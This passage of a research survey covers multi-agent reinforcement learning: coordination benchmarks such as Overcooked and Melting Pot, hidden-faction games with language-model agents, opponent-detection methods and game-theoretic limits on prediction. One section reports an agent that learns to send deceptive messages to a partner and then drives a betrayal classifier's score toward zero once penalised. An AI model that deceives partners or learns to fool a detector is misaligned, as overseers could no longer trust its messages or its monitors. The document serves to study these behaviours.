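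*PopGen* (2026) isolates the problem by pairing the agent with scripted partners that each do only part of the job. The table gives the agent's average contribution per episode to the work its partner left undone. POPPLAY is the paper's own method.

| What the partner does | What the agent must do | Self-play agent | POPPLAY agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loads and starts the pot | Serve soup | 5.55 soups | 8.14 soups |
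| Only loads the pot | Start the pot and serve | 0 soups | 0.72 soups |
| Fetches a dish and serves | Load onions | 0 onions | 5.18 onions |
| Waits for soup and serves | Load onions | 0 onions | 5.20 onions |

With the partner that only loads the pot, the self-play agent fetched a dish 22 times per episode but never scooped any soup, because it never started the pot. It had evidently learned half of a routine and relied on its partner for the rest. Fictitious co-play, an older method that trains an agent with many self-play partners at different stages of skill, also served no soup with this partner. POPPLAY was much better at doing the steps its partners left out, but it served less than one soup per episode in the hardest case.

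Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether training one agent in many different kitchens would lead it to learn more general habits through self-play. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that this helps, but not enough. They compared cross-environment cooperation (CEC), an earlier method of this kind, with their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). CECP first trains several self-play agents in randomly generated worlds. It then trains a new agent with frozen copies of them saved early, midway and late in their training, and has it predict the next state of the world as a side task. In a simple gridworld where both agents must stand on the same one of two goals, CEC agents earned about half as much reward as CECP agents when both the partner and the goal positions were new.

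In Overcooked, CECP never trained in the five original kitchens, yet on average it outperformed agents that had trained in each of them separately. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play for 200 steps with each of six kinds of agent, in only two kitchens. CECP earned the most, and people rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. In a study with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also found that training with varied, imperfect partners helped. Its agents bumped into their human partners less often per delivery.

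CECP also seems to detect how skilled its partner is. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from the agent's internal state whether an AI partner came from early, middle or late in training. Its accuracy was above chance and rose during the episode, while the same test on CEC failed. When one pot held two onions and a nearer pot held one, CECP filled the first pot if its partner was weak, which ensured that at least one soup would start cooking. With a skilled partner, it used the nearer pot and left the last onion to the partner. Zhang and colleagues caution that the internal state captures broad skill and not the partner's specific intentions. An agent in Overcooked can learn that its partner is incompetent, but never has to consider whether its partner is hostile.

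### Unfamiliar populations in Melting Pot

Melting Pot covers a much wider range of motives. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes over 50 worlds and over 250 test scenarios, in which players' interests may coincide, conflict or do some of each. An agent usually sees an 11 × 11 window, with nine rows ahead of it and one behind. Developers may train their agents in a world for as long as they like. The test then adds bots that the agents have never met, called the background population.

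In resident mode, the trained agents outnumber the bots, and the scenario usually tests whether the agents' way of interacting still works when a few unfamiliar bots join them. In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the trained agents, which often have to adapt to the bots' conventions. The score in both modes is the average reward of the trained agents, excluding the bots' rewards.

In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour ripens faster the more of it there is. A player gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one visitor scenario, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve bots that plant green ones. The four can't turn the field red on their own, so they have to go along with green. In a second scenario, the bots plant red, and the same four agents can follow their own preference. An agent that always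 plants red would do well only in the second scenario, so doing well in both requires watching what the majority does.

The bots don't learn during a test, but some respond to what others do. In Clean Up, a game about contributing to a public good, one bot cleans only if other players are cleaning. Like the placer that copies the agent's last choice, it follows a fixed rule for responding to others.

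Agapiou and colleagues trained three standard algorithms for a billion steps per agent. The simplest, a general-purpose method called ACB, did best on average, and the only one designed for several agents came last. They also trained versions that shared rewards among all players. These versions did worse overall, but only they did significantly better than random in Clean Up, and they did best in worlds based on the prisoner's dilemma. In several groups of worlds, including Collaborative Cooking, the suite's counterpart to Overcooked, no version generalised. Agapiou and colleagues did not tune each algorithm carefully, and they present these results as a rough guide to off-the-shelf methods.

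The same paper acknowledges problems with its scores. To compare scenarios, Agapiou and colleagues rescale the results so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. They meant the 0 to go to an agent that acts at random and the 1 to go to an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario. But they list 16 scenarios in which their exploiter did no better than the random agent. A different exploiter solved the problem in five of them. In the other 11, the top score goes to whichever agent did best, so the results look better than they are.

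In Coins, a relative of the Coin Game, the random agent sets the bottom of the scale, and its score is so low that selfish play looks nearly perfect. In a made-up example, if the random agent scores −100, a selfish agent 0 and the best agent 5, the selfish agent's rescaled score is 100/105, or about 0.95. None of the algorithms learned to cooperate in Coins. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of competent bots, while the trained agents interfered with them.

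The main score also ignores what happens to the bots. An agent that earns 10 by helping them gets the same score as one that earns 10 by robbing them. Agapiou and colleagues suggest reporting the bots' average reward as a secondary measure. For a test of cooperation and exploitation, this measure seems as important as the main score.

### A partner that can lie

*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) introduces an environment where, unlike the environments above, each agent depends on what the others tell it. Each agent has its own small gridworld with food in it, but sees only the other agents' worlds and the messages they send. To eat, it has to choose a location in its own world, so it needs the others to tell it where the food is.

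With two agents, Alice and Bob, Alice has a reason to lie, because if she sends Bob to an empty spot, his food goes uneaten and may appear in her world next round. But each turn without food makes an agent hungrier, and hunger adds random noise to its messages. Suppose Bob reports a piece of food worth 0.8 by sending 0.8 for its location and 0 for all others, and each missed meal raises the noise limit by 0.15. After two missed meals, noise of up to 0.3 in either direction can't change which location has the highest number, but after three, noise of up to 0.45 can. To keep Bob's messages reliable, Alice therefore has to let him eat fairly often.

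Pittaras trained an agent, Alice, for 100,000 steps in five-tile worlds with another agent, Bob, that always told the truth. He counted a betrayal whenever the strongest signal in Alice's intended message pointed to a tile without food. Betrayals became more common than accurate messages, and Alice earned more than Bob. This count doesn't distinguish lies from mistakes, and Alice was still learning how to send messages. It also isn't surprising that Alice benefited from betraying Bob, since Bob never retaliated.

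Betrayal was hard to detect. Pittaras trained a classifier on 33 features of play, such as hunger, rewards and past messages. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed betrayals and false alarms, was 68%, compared with 49% for a probabilistic baseline. When he used the classifier's output to penalise Alice during training, she learned to bring her betrayal score close to zero. Pittaras suggests that the features may not capture deception precisely enough. He never trained an agent with a dishonest partner and lists this as future work. The environment could be used to test whether an agent notices when a trusted partner betrays it, but the published experiments test only whether an agent learns to betray.

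### Six agents on two hidden teams

*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) puts two hostile teams in one gridworld and hides which team each agent is on. Three Blue and three Red agents share an 8 × 8 grid for 40 turns. Each agent is a language model that follows its team's "constitution", a ranked list of rules in plain English such as "deposit first" or "sabotage opponents". The agents gather wood, stone and gems for their team's building projects. They can also talk, give things away, steal (with a 40% chance of success) and attack (with a 25% chance). Between games, another language model rewrites the teams' rules and keeps versions that score well.

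A team's score is

S = 0.5 P + 0.3 V − 0.2 C,

where P is progress on its own projects, V is the share of its agents that survive and C is how often it attacks its own members. Initially, the search tried to raise each team's own S. Red started with rules about sabotage, but evolved into a second productive team that mostly built its own projects. The two teams' scores were almost uncorrelated (+0.088), because nothing in Red's score rewarded it for harming Blue. Kumar and colleagues then changed Red's target to its own score minus Blue's, which made it a genuine opponent. Hostile instructions had not been enough to keep Red hostile while it gained nothing from hostility.

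With the new target, Red evolved against a fixed set of cooperative Blue rules for 30 generations and never caught up, trailing by 0.27 on average. When the researchers cut the success rate of solo attacks by a factor of five, to 5%, and raised that of joint attacks to 60%, Red trailed by 0.66. They take this as evidence that requiring coordination makes attacks harder, but the lower success rate of solo attacks could explain much of the change.

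Red finished 0.27 ahead when both teams could evolve and see all six agents' actions, and 0.42 ahead when Blue could see only its own members' actions. This fits the idea that knowing the other side's actions helps, but each result comes from a single run with only two games per evaluation. In the second run, Red's lead fell from 0.50 at generation 20 to 0.11 at generation 25, so the difference between the final figures could easily be noise.

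Kumar and colleagues also tried rewarding Red only for keeping Blue's score down. A hand-written 20-line program did this better than any evolved constitution, killing every Blue agent by turn 8. It walks to the nearest agent that isn't an ally and attacks, which requires identifying its allies. The language-model agents didn't have team labels. Some of the gap may exist because they had trouble telling friend from foe, but the experiments scored only the teams' results, not whether agents identified one another correctly.

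### Helpful and hostile partners in one run

*Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) uses a trust game that mixes several attitudes more directly, though it has no grid. An agent plays repeatedly with four partners, each with a hidden type (cooperator, reciprocator, exploiter or random) and a hidden stance towards the agent (trusting, neutral or hostile). The agent invests between 0 and 5, and the partner cooperates or defects. The size of the investment affects the partner's stance, so the agent can turn a partner against itself. This is close to putting the friend, the foe and the neutral placer into one game and letting the agent's behaviour change which of them it meets.

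*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) instead includes a task that hides the value of cooperation. Two agents choose how much to cooperate over 100 steps without knowing how much their efforts complement each other. An agent has to cooperate for a while to find out, and wastes that effort if they complement each other little. It could also mistake a poor result for a sign of an unhelpful partner, even when the partner is doing its share.

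Training with a mix of partners also changes what agents learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Weis and colleagues found that agents learned to cooperate when they trained with both players with fixed strategies and other learners. Agents that trained only with another learner learned to defect. The explanation is that agents facing varied opponents learn to adapt quickly within a game, which lets others extort them. When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

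An agent can also cooperate without judging its partner. In a 5 × 5 gridworld from *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026), an agent earns 3 in its own "defection zone" if the other is in the cooperation zone, and nothing if the other is elsewhere. Agents trained to expect an adversarial partner both cooperated, because defecting against such a partner would earn nothing. An evaluator who saw only the cooperation might wrongly conclude that the agents trusted each other.

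Among the gridworlds, the hidden-faction world is most similar to the friend-or-foe rooms, because it has allies and enemies that the agent can't tell apart by label. However, an evaluator can calculate the best play in the rooms, while nobody knows the best play in the hidden-faction world.

| Environment | Friends and foes both present? | Is the attitude hidden? | Does the other adapt? | Is the best play known? |
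|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend-or-foe rooms | Yes, in separate rooms | The placer's prediction is hidden | Friend and foe do, by a set formula | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No, the other is partner or rival depending on the food | No, the rewards are the same for all | Depends on the co-player | Only the highest team total |
| Overcooked | No, the reward is shared | No, but skill and habits are | People do, proxies and scripts don't | Nearly, in two kitchens with a known partner |
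| Melting Pot | Yes, across scenarios | Yes, the bots are unfamiliar | Some bots react, none learn | No |
| Betrayal environment | Possible, but the tests used an honest partner | Yes, a message may be false | Not in the tests | No |
| Hidden-faction gridworld | Yes, in the same game | Yes | Rules evolve between games | Only for pure attack |
| Trust game with four partners | Yes, in the same run | Yes | Yes, the stance changes | Calculable in principle, since partners are scripted |

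## Can an agent tell a reacting opponent from one that follows a fixed rule?

Suppose an agent and another player have both cooperated in all twenty rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The other player may be cooperating unconditionally, following tit-for-tat, or learning, and have found that cooperation brings more reward. All three behave the same way as long as the agent cooperates, so watching for longer doesn't help. To tell them apart, the agent has to defect and see how the other player responds, but some players will never cooperate again after a defection.

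### What a test defection costs

*REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2026) tests agents on a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and loses 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 5, and the other player loses 3. If both players cooperate in every round, each therefore earns 90.

Suppose instead that the agent defects in round 1, cooperates until it can tell which opponent it faces, and then settles on the best steady response. The table includes an unforgiving player, which cooperates until the agent first defects and then defects in every later round.

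| Other player | Without the test | With the test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 90 | 148 | +58 |
| Tit-for-tat | 90 | 86 | −4 |
| Never forgives | 90 | −28 | −118 |

Testing a tit-for-tat player loses the agent little reward because one cooperative move restores cooperation. Against an unforgiving player, the agent learns the rule too late to benefit from it. If the agent has ruled out tit-for-tat, the test raises its expected reward only when an unconditional cooperator is at least about twice as likely as an unforgiving player. Waiting barely changes this threshold because the possible gain and loss shrink together as fewer rounds remain. Both kinds of player also cooperate until the test, so the earlier rounds don't help the agent tell them apart.

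### When a learner is also a fixed rule

Game theorists define a strategy for a repeated game as a function from everything that has happened so far to the probabilities of the next action. Nachbar (1996) points out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that such a strategy already includes how the player will learn. A learner therefore follows a fixed rule that depends on a long history, and the practical question is how much of that history affects its next move.

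The smoothing foe with *w* = 0.5 looks like a learner, but after the first round it makes the same choices as a foe that keeps no estimate and fills the box the agent didn't open last. No experiment could therefore tell the two apart. The agent doesn't need to, since switching boxes every round beats both.

The agent can detect a longer memory by changing its choices. If it opens the left box for a long time and then switches to the right, it finds a reward for one round when *w* is 0.5 and for seven rounds when *w* is 0.9. To look for slower learning, the agent can repeat a sequence of choices hundreds of rounds later and check whether the placer still responds in the same way. This check can't distinguish a fixed rule from a learner that has already settled or one that changes too slowly for the agent to notice.

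### A test for reaction

Ortega and Legg propose a test that doesn't require the agent to know the other party's rule. Let π be the agent's private strategy, x its action and z what the environment does. The test uses the conditional mutual information I(π; z | x), which measures how much knowing π improves a prediction of z when x is already known. If the strategy affects the environment only through the visible action, this quantity is zero. If it is above zero, the environment must have some information about the strategy itself.

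The agent has to vary its strategy, because a strategy that never changes can't be correlated with anything. The easiest way is to always open left for one block of rounds and always open right for another. But the formula, applied literally, gives zero for these blocks even when the placer is a foe, because the box the agent opened already reveals which block it was in, so π adds no information beyond x. In the two-box game, the agent can instead compare the placements in the two blocks directly, because the placer fills a box before the agent chooses and can't be responding to the choice.

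If the other party moves after seeing the agent's action, the agent needs mixed strategies. It could open the left box 90% of the time in one block of rounds and 10% in another, then compare only the rounds in which it opened the left box. With a default of 0.4 for the left box and an attitude parameter β of −1 (a foe), the reward would be in the left box in 23% of those rounds in the first block and 60% in the second.

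A positive result shows that the other party reacts, but not that it learns or has a motive. For example, a placer that copies the agent's last choice would look like a perfect friend, because it would fill the left box throughout one block and the right box throughout the other, apart from the first round.

The agent can also test whether the placer sees only past choices or has some other access to the strategy. If the placer sees only past choices, knowing π adds nothing to a prediction based on the full history of those choices. This kind of placer is also much easier to detect. An agent that tosses a coin each round will notice that the *w* = 0.5 foe always fills the box the agent did not choose in the previous round. A neutral placer with even odds would do that for ten rounds in a row with probability 1 in 1,024. The agent gives up no reward compared with its safe strategy. However,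 a foe that knows the strategy itself would show no reaction to a fair coin.

### How many rounds the test takes

With pure blocks and the default of 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, Ortega and Legg's formula gives the chance that the reward is on the left. If those chances are p₁ and p₂ in the two blocks, a standard approximation for the number of rounds needed per block is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

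The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm with a neutral placer and an 80% chance of detecting a real reaction.

| β | Reward on left when agent always opens left | Reward on left when agent always opens right | Rounds per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20% | 64% | about 16 |
| −0.1 | 37.6% | 42.4% | about 1,600 |

When β is a tenth as large, the gap between the blocks is roughly a tenth as large, and the test takes about a hundred times as many rounds. A friend with a β of the same size gives the same two percentages in reverse order, so the direction of the gap distinguishes a friend from a foe.

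The two blocks also let the agent separate a reaction from a lopsided default, which it can't do under Ortega and Legg's definition by playing only one strategy. The odds of a reward on the left are the default odds multiplied by e^β in one block and by e^−β in the other. Half the logarithm of the ratio of the first odds to the second is β, whatever the default. The agent can then recover the default from the same data, as long as the default doesn't change between blocks.

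The agent gives up only about 7 rewards to detect the strong foe, since the 32 rounds earn about 9 and coin tosses would have earned 16. If the agent would otherwise have kept opening the right-hand box, which the default favours, learning to toss a coin instead makes up that loss in about 50 rounds. Detecting the weak foe takes 1,600 rounds of opening left, which earn about 320 fewer rewards than opening right would. The agent gains nothing from detecting it, because opening right is the best strategy at β = −0.1, just as it is with a neutral placer. In this game, at least, the agent can therefore ignore the reaction that is hardest to detect.

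These numbers depend on the placer adjusting to each block immediately and on nothing else changing. If the odds drift over time for unrelated reasons, the drift will look like a reaction when one long block follows another. Many short blocks in random order would guard against this, but a placer with a long memory may not adjust before a short block ends.

### Inferring attitude while playing

An agent can also estimate β without setting aside test rounds. Ortega and Legg suggest treating their model as a likelihood, P(z | β, θ, π), where θ describes the default placement. After each round, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about β and θ. The likelihood depends on π, the agent's strategy in that round, so the same placement can be evidence for different attitudes at different times.

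Suppose the agent knows the default is (0.4, 0.6) and considers a foe (β = −1), a neutral placer (β = 0) and a friend (β = 1) equally likely. It commits to opening left and finds a reward there. The probability of this placement was 0.20 with a foe, 0.40 with a neutral placer and 0.64 with a friend, so the agent's beliefs in the three become 0.16, 0.32 and 0.52. If it then commits to opening right and finds a reward there too, its beliefs become 0.08, 0.29 and 0.63.

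The agent can choose its next strategy by Thompson sampling, which draws one β and one θ at random according to the agent's current beliefs and plays the best response to them. In the example, the agent usually draws the friend or the neutral placer and opens right, but occasionally it draws the foe and randomises. It experiments when plausible candidates have different best responses, and does so less often as evidence accumulates. The agent may never find out whether it faces a friend or a neutral placer, but in this game the best response to both is to open right.

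Ortega and colleagues used this method in their 2015 paper on reactive bandits. They report in their poster that the learner found the true attitude parameter very quickly and converged to the best mix of arms. This is encouraging, but the bandit belonged to the family of models that the learner assumed. The likelihood assumes that the environment reacts to the agent's current strategy. A placer that must infer the strategy from past choices would lag behind an agent that keeps changing it, so the agent would probably underestimate how strongly the placer reacts.

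### Matching the opponent to a library

Bayesian policy reuse represents the opponent as one of several types rather than by a continuous attitude. The agent stores a good response to each type and uses Bayes' rule to judge which type it faces. It can then switch to the stored response without learning one from scratch.

An agent that uses plain Bayesian updating is slow to detect a change of type. Suppose the library contains a friend that fills the agent's favoured box with probability 0.9 and a foe that does so with probability 0.1. Each reward in that box multiplies the odds of a friend by nine. If the placer turns hostile after 20 such rewards, the agent must find the box empty 20 times before the two types are equally likely again. If the agent never lets the probability of any type fall below 1%, three empty boxes in a row make the foe more likely.

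Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe two other methods that look for changes in the opponent directly and don't need a library at the start. MDP-CL explores at random for a set number of rounds and builds a model of the opponent as an MDP. It then learns another model from newer data and compares the two. DriftER uses its model to predict the opponent's actions and monitors the error rate. It is guaranteed to detect a switch with high probability. Both methods assume that the opponent stays the same long enough for the agent to learn a model.

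BPR+, an extension of Bayesian policy reuse, and its deep-learning version assume that the opponent switches only occasionally between stationary strategies. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) says that both methods rely on rewards to notice a switch, which makes sudden changes hard to detect when rewards aren't regular. The paper proposes tracking a running error in the predicted actions instead, though its method still chooses among a fixed set of opponent policies. Rewards can also conceal a switch completely. In the two-box game, an agent that tosses a coin earns one half on average from every placer, so its average reward stays the same when the placer switches strategies.

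A reacting opponent causes a different problem, because it may change whenever the agent changes its policy. The agent would record these changes as switches between stationary types and might never notice that it was causing them. It could check whether the switches tend to follow changes in its own policy, which amounts to applying Ortega and Legg's test to whole policies.

*Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (2018) addresses opponents that also use policy reuse. Its algorithm, Bayes-ToMoP, models such an opponent's beliefs and can learn a new response to an unfamiliar strategy. The paper proves a guarantee for detecting the opponent's strategy and reports better results than earlier methods, but the algorithm handles only two players. More recently, *Opponent Modeling with In-context Search* drops the explicit list. A network estimates the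 opponent's current policy from the history of play, and the agent uses the estimate to search a few steps ahead before acting.

### Having the evidence but not using it

An agent may learn to ignore information that is sufficient to tell its partners apart. Pedersen and Crandall gave agents ready-made behaviours, such as "always defect" or a form of tit-for-tat, and trained deep Q-networks to choose among them in each round. The agents had no library of opponent types, so they had to work out from recent events which behaviour would succeed.

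In one of the three games, three hunters on a grid pursue a stag or a hare. Catching the stag takes all three hunters and earns each 20 points, while one hunter can catch the hare alone for 10. The standard training method was ε-greedy, in which the agent mostly takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally a random one. Of the 90 agents trained this way, 41 always chose to hunt the hare and 49 always chose to hunt the stag, whatever their partners did.

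Pedersen and Crandall's alternative, REGAETune, separates exploration from exploitation. The agent first chooses behaviours at random and trains a model on the results. It then follows that model's recommendations and uses the new data to train a final model. Pedersen and Crandall rated each agent by the lower of its scores with cooperative partners and with uncooperative partners, so that an agent couldn't do well by always playing the same way. The average rating across the games rose from 0.188 with ε-greedy training to 0.418 with REGAETune. The choice of input features affected the rating much less than the training method did.

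Seven people played the stag hunt, and they mostly went for the stag every time and scored only 0.049, although this was a small sample with no prior training. The prisoner's dilemma tests used partners that always defected, followed tit-for-tat or were copies of the agent. Without a dedicated unconditional cooperator or an unforgiving player, these tests could show whether an agent can tell cooperative partners from hostile ones, but not whether it knows why a partner is cooperating.

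### Limits on learning to predict

A longer list of types or a better way of updating beliefs can't solve the problem for every opponent. Nachbar argues that for any rule that forecasts the placer's next move from the history, there could be a placer that always fills the left box when the rule gives left a probability of one half or less, and fills the right box otherwise. The rule's forecast would then be wrong by at least one half in every round.

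That placer is contrived, and an agent might do better against an opponent that simply pursues its own interests. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that players learn to predict each other if each player's initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. Nachbar's main result, published in its final form in 1997, shows why this condition is hard to satisfy.

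His example also works in the two-box game. Suppose the agent and a foe each believe that the other will always pick left, always pick right, or toss a coin every round. The best reply is to watch the other's first move and then exploit it, but neither player considers that the other might do this. Say the agent opens left in round 1 and the foe fills right. The agent concludes that the foe may always fill right, so it opens right from then on. The foe had planned to fill right for as long as the agent opened left. When the agent switches boxes, the foe can only conclude that it is tossing a coin. Every placement is equally good against a coin, so the foe has no reason to stop filling right. It loses every round after the first and remains certain that the agent is choosing at random.

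Adding "watch and then exploit" to the list makes the best reply more complicated, and the new best reply is also missing from the list. Nachbar proves this for lists that meet a condition he calls neutrality. Roughly, the list must not depend on the payoffs, must treat players and actions alike, and must include simple variants of any strategy it contains. If a list is neutral, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy on the list and also find a best reply on it. The theorem covers games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy (one that is never worse than any alternative), provided the players are impatient enough. In matching pennies and some other games, it holds for any level of patience. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the result to weaker conditions on beliefs.

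This suggests that policy reuse is limited when two agents try to identify each other from the same library, because each is probably doing something the library doesn't contain. Bayes-ToMoP deals with this by modelling an opponent that reuses policies, but an agent running Bayes-ToMoP is itself a new type of opponent.

The theorem shows only that prediction can fail. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to be able to learn only the optimal strategies on a list, not all of them. Under this weaker requirement, players can rationally learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games. Friends trying to meet at the same box are playing a coordination game, so they are in a better position than foes to learn an equilibrium.

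Nachbar's players know each other's payoffs. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, consider players who don't, and they place no restrictions on beliefs or learning rules. They start with a two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. Before play begins, they change each payoff once by a small random amount. Each player knows its own payoffs but only the distribution of the other's. If the changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error in its predicted probabilities for the other's next action goes to zero.

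The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose a reward is worth 1.003 to the agent in the left box and 0.998 in the right. The agent is indifferent between the boxes only if it thinks the foe will fill the left one with probability 0.49875. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given round, so the agent's forecast can take only finitely many values. Because the payoffs are drawn at random, the chance that one of those values exactly equals the indifference probability is zero. The agent therefore opens one box for certain. If the foe predicts this, it fills the other box for certain. But if the agent had predicted that, it would have opened the other box. So in every round, at least one of them must forecast badly. Most of Foster and Young's proof extends this argument to players who plan ahead.

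The theorem depends on perfect rationality, which makes a player choose one action with certainty if it has even the slightest preference. The theorem does not cover an agent that shifts its probabilities gradually as one option becomes better, as in Ortega and Legg's model with a moderate α. Foster and Young also extend the result to any finite game with normally distributed changes to the payoffs, but there they prove only that failure has a positive probability. That probability could be very small, because the proof relies on the chance that random changes turn the original game into one of the difficult ones.

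### Playing well without predicting

An agent can fail to predict its opponent and still do well. When two players use fictitious play in matching pennies, each comes to believe that the other is tossing a fair coin. Both are wrong, and their choices usually contain patterns that a coin wouldn't produce. Nachbar notes that the frequencies of their moves, separately and jointly, still converge to those of the equilibrium. This doesn't hold in general. In some games with more than two actions, fictitious play cycles in ways that an outside observer would easily see but the players never detect.

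Foster and Young's theorem also applies most directly to games like the two-box game with a foe, where the agent can protect itself by tossing a coin. But an agent that tosses a coin loses the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling of Static Opponents in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) makes this objection to equilibrium strategies, which can perform well but don't use the data an agent collects from repeated encounters.

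An agent doesn't need a forecast to keep its regret low either. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called Repeated Policy Regret for opponents whose strategies depend on the history of play. Like policy regret, it is meant to account for how the opponent would have responded if the agent had chosen differently.

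## Can an evaluator tell a learned opponent model from a fixed habit?

An agent can play well without predicting anyone, so an evaluator can't tell from a high score whether it has learned an opponent model. Gallego and colleagues knew that their level-2 agent had a model of the foe because they built it in. With a neural network trained only to earn reward, the evaluator has to look for evidence of a model in the agent's behaviour or in the numbers inside the network.

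### Two players that make the same moves

Four simple players for the two-box game show how little the scores can reveal. The sticker always opens the left box. The coin-flipper opens each box half the time. The alternator opens whichever box it didn't open last. The tracker knows the foe's smoothing formula, computes the foe's estimate *p* of the chance that it will open left, and opens the box that this estimate makes less likely. The alternator and the tracker both start with left. The friend and the foe predict the player by exponential smoothing from an even estimate, and the neutral placer fills the left box 70% of the time. After the first round, the average rewards are:

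| Player | Friend | Foe | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alternator | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tracker | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The alternator and the tracker tie in every column because they make the same moves. Each choice moves the estimate past one half, so the tracker always switches.

This happens at every smoothing weight *w* between 0 and 1. Opening left raises the estimate above one half if it was above 1 − 1/(2*w*), and opening right lowers it below one half if it was below 1/(2*w*). When a player alternates and the estimate starts at one half, it stays between *w*/(1 + *w*) and 1 − *w*/2, which is always within those limits. For example, when *w* is 0.8, the limits are 0.375 and 0.625, and the estimate stays between 0.44 and 0.60.

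The tracker computes its estimate from its own past choices, so its moves don't depend on the placements either. Like the level-2 agent, it assumes it faces a foe, so it does badly with a friend. An evaluator couldn't tell which of the two programs was playing, even after running all three placers for any number of rounds.

### Forcing an unusual history

To tell them apart, the evaluator has to push the estimate outside those limits. Suppose the foe keeps 80% of its old estimate each round, so *w* is 0.8. The evaluator overrides the player's first ten choices and opens the left box every time, which raises the estimate from 0.5 to 1 − 0.5 × 0.8^10, or about 0.95. Then the player chooses for itself. The foe fills the right box whenever its estimate is above one half, and the table shows that estimate before each round.

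| Round | Estimate for tracker | Tracker opens | Estimate for alternator | Alternator opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right, wins | 0.95 | right, wins |
| 2 | 0.76 | right, wins | 0.76 | left, loses |
| 3 | 0.61 | right, wins | 0.81 | right, wins |
| 4 | 0.48 | left, wins | 0.64 | left, loses |
| 5 | 0.59 | right, wins | 0.72 | right, wins |
| 6 | 0.47 | left, wins | 0.57 | left, loses |
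| 7 | 0.58 | right, wins | 0.66 | right, wins |
| 8 | 0.46 | left, wins | 0.53 | left, loses |
| 9 | 0.57 | right, wins | 0.62 | right, wins |
| 10 | 0.45 | left, wins | 0.497 | left, wins |

The tracker opens right three times and never loses. The alternator loses four rounds before the estimate returns to a value at which alternating works, then wins every round after that. An evaluator who looked only at the average over 1,000 rounds would hardly notice these losses, because they lower the score by less than half a percent.

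One forced history can rule out the alternator, but not a habit of opening right three times after a long run of left. The evaluator can distinguish that habit from the tracker by varying the length of the run. After one forced choice, the tracker opens right once before returning to left. It opens right twice after two or three forced choices, three times after four to thirteen, and four times after fourteen or more.

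The test can't separate the two players if *w* is 0.5 or less, because only the player's last choice then affects the foe. The alternator and the tracker therefore agree after every history. A neural network with a good model of the foe could also fail the test. It may never have opened left ten times in a row against a foe during training, and the unfamiliar input could disrupt its play.

### A friend that turns into a foe

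The forced history tests whether a player tracks the foe's estimate, but not whether it can distinguish a friendly placer from a hostile one. To test that, the evaluator can let a friend place the rewards for ten rounds, then turn the friend into a foe that keeps the same estimate.

Two more players are useful here. One repeats its last choice after finding a reward and switches after finding an empty box, a habit that game theorists call win-stay, lose-shift. The other, the attitude tracker, computes the placer's estimate and assumes that the placer is a friend until a box that it expected to be full turns out to be empty. From then on it plays against a foe. If *w* is 0.8 and the friend happens to guess the first round correctly, the results are:

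| Player | Average with the friend, after round 1 | Rewards in the first ten rounds with the foe |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | 1 | 0 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.5 | 5 on average |
| Alternator | 0 | 10 |
| Tracker | 0 | 10 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 6 |
| Attitude tracker | 1 | 9 |

The alternator and the tracker behave the same way after the switch as before it, and both go from never finding the reward to always finding it. An evaluator therefore can't use the switch to tell them apart, though their scores with the friend show that neither had recognised it as a friend.

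The win-stay, lose-shift habit and the attitude tracker make the same choices for four rounds after the switch. Both lose once on the left and then find three rewards on the right. By the fifth round, the foe's estimate has dropped below one half, so the foe fills the left box. The attitude tracker switches to the left box in time to get the reward, while the habit stays on the right and from then on wins only every other round. An evaluator who stopped after four rounds could not have distinguished the habit, which remembers one result, from the tracker, which models both the foe's estimate and attitude.

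### What each kind of evidence can prove

In these tests, the evaluator changes the opponent or the history and observes what the agent does. An evaluator with access to the agent's network can also remove a signal, or read or edit the network's internal state.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or held-out opponents | The behaviour isn't a habit that suits only the training opponents | That no other habit would suit the new ones too |
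| Removing the model's output | The finished policy relies on that signal | That the signal matters as a prediction, or that it never helped during training |
| Reading predictions from the internal state | The network carries information about the other agent | That the policy uses the information |
| Editing the internal state | The edited part affects what the agent does | That the edit changed only the prediction |

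Petran and Edelkamp used removal when they blanked their agent's heatmap, which let them separate help during training from use during play.

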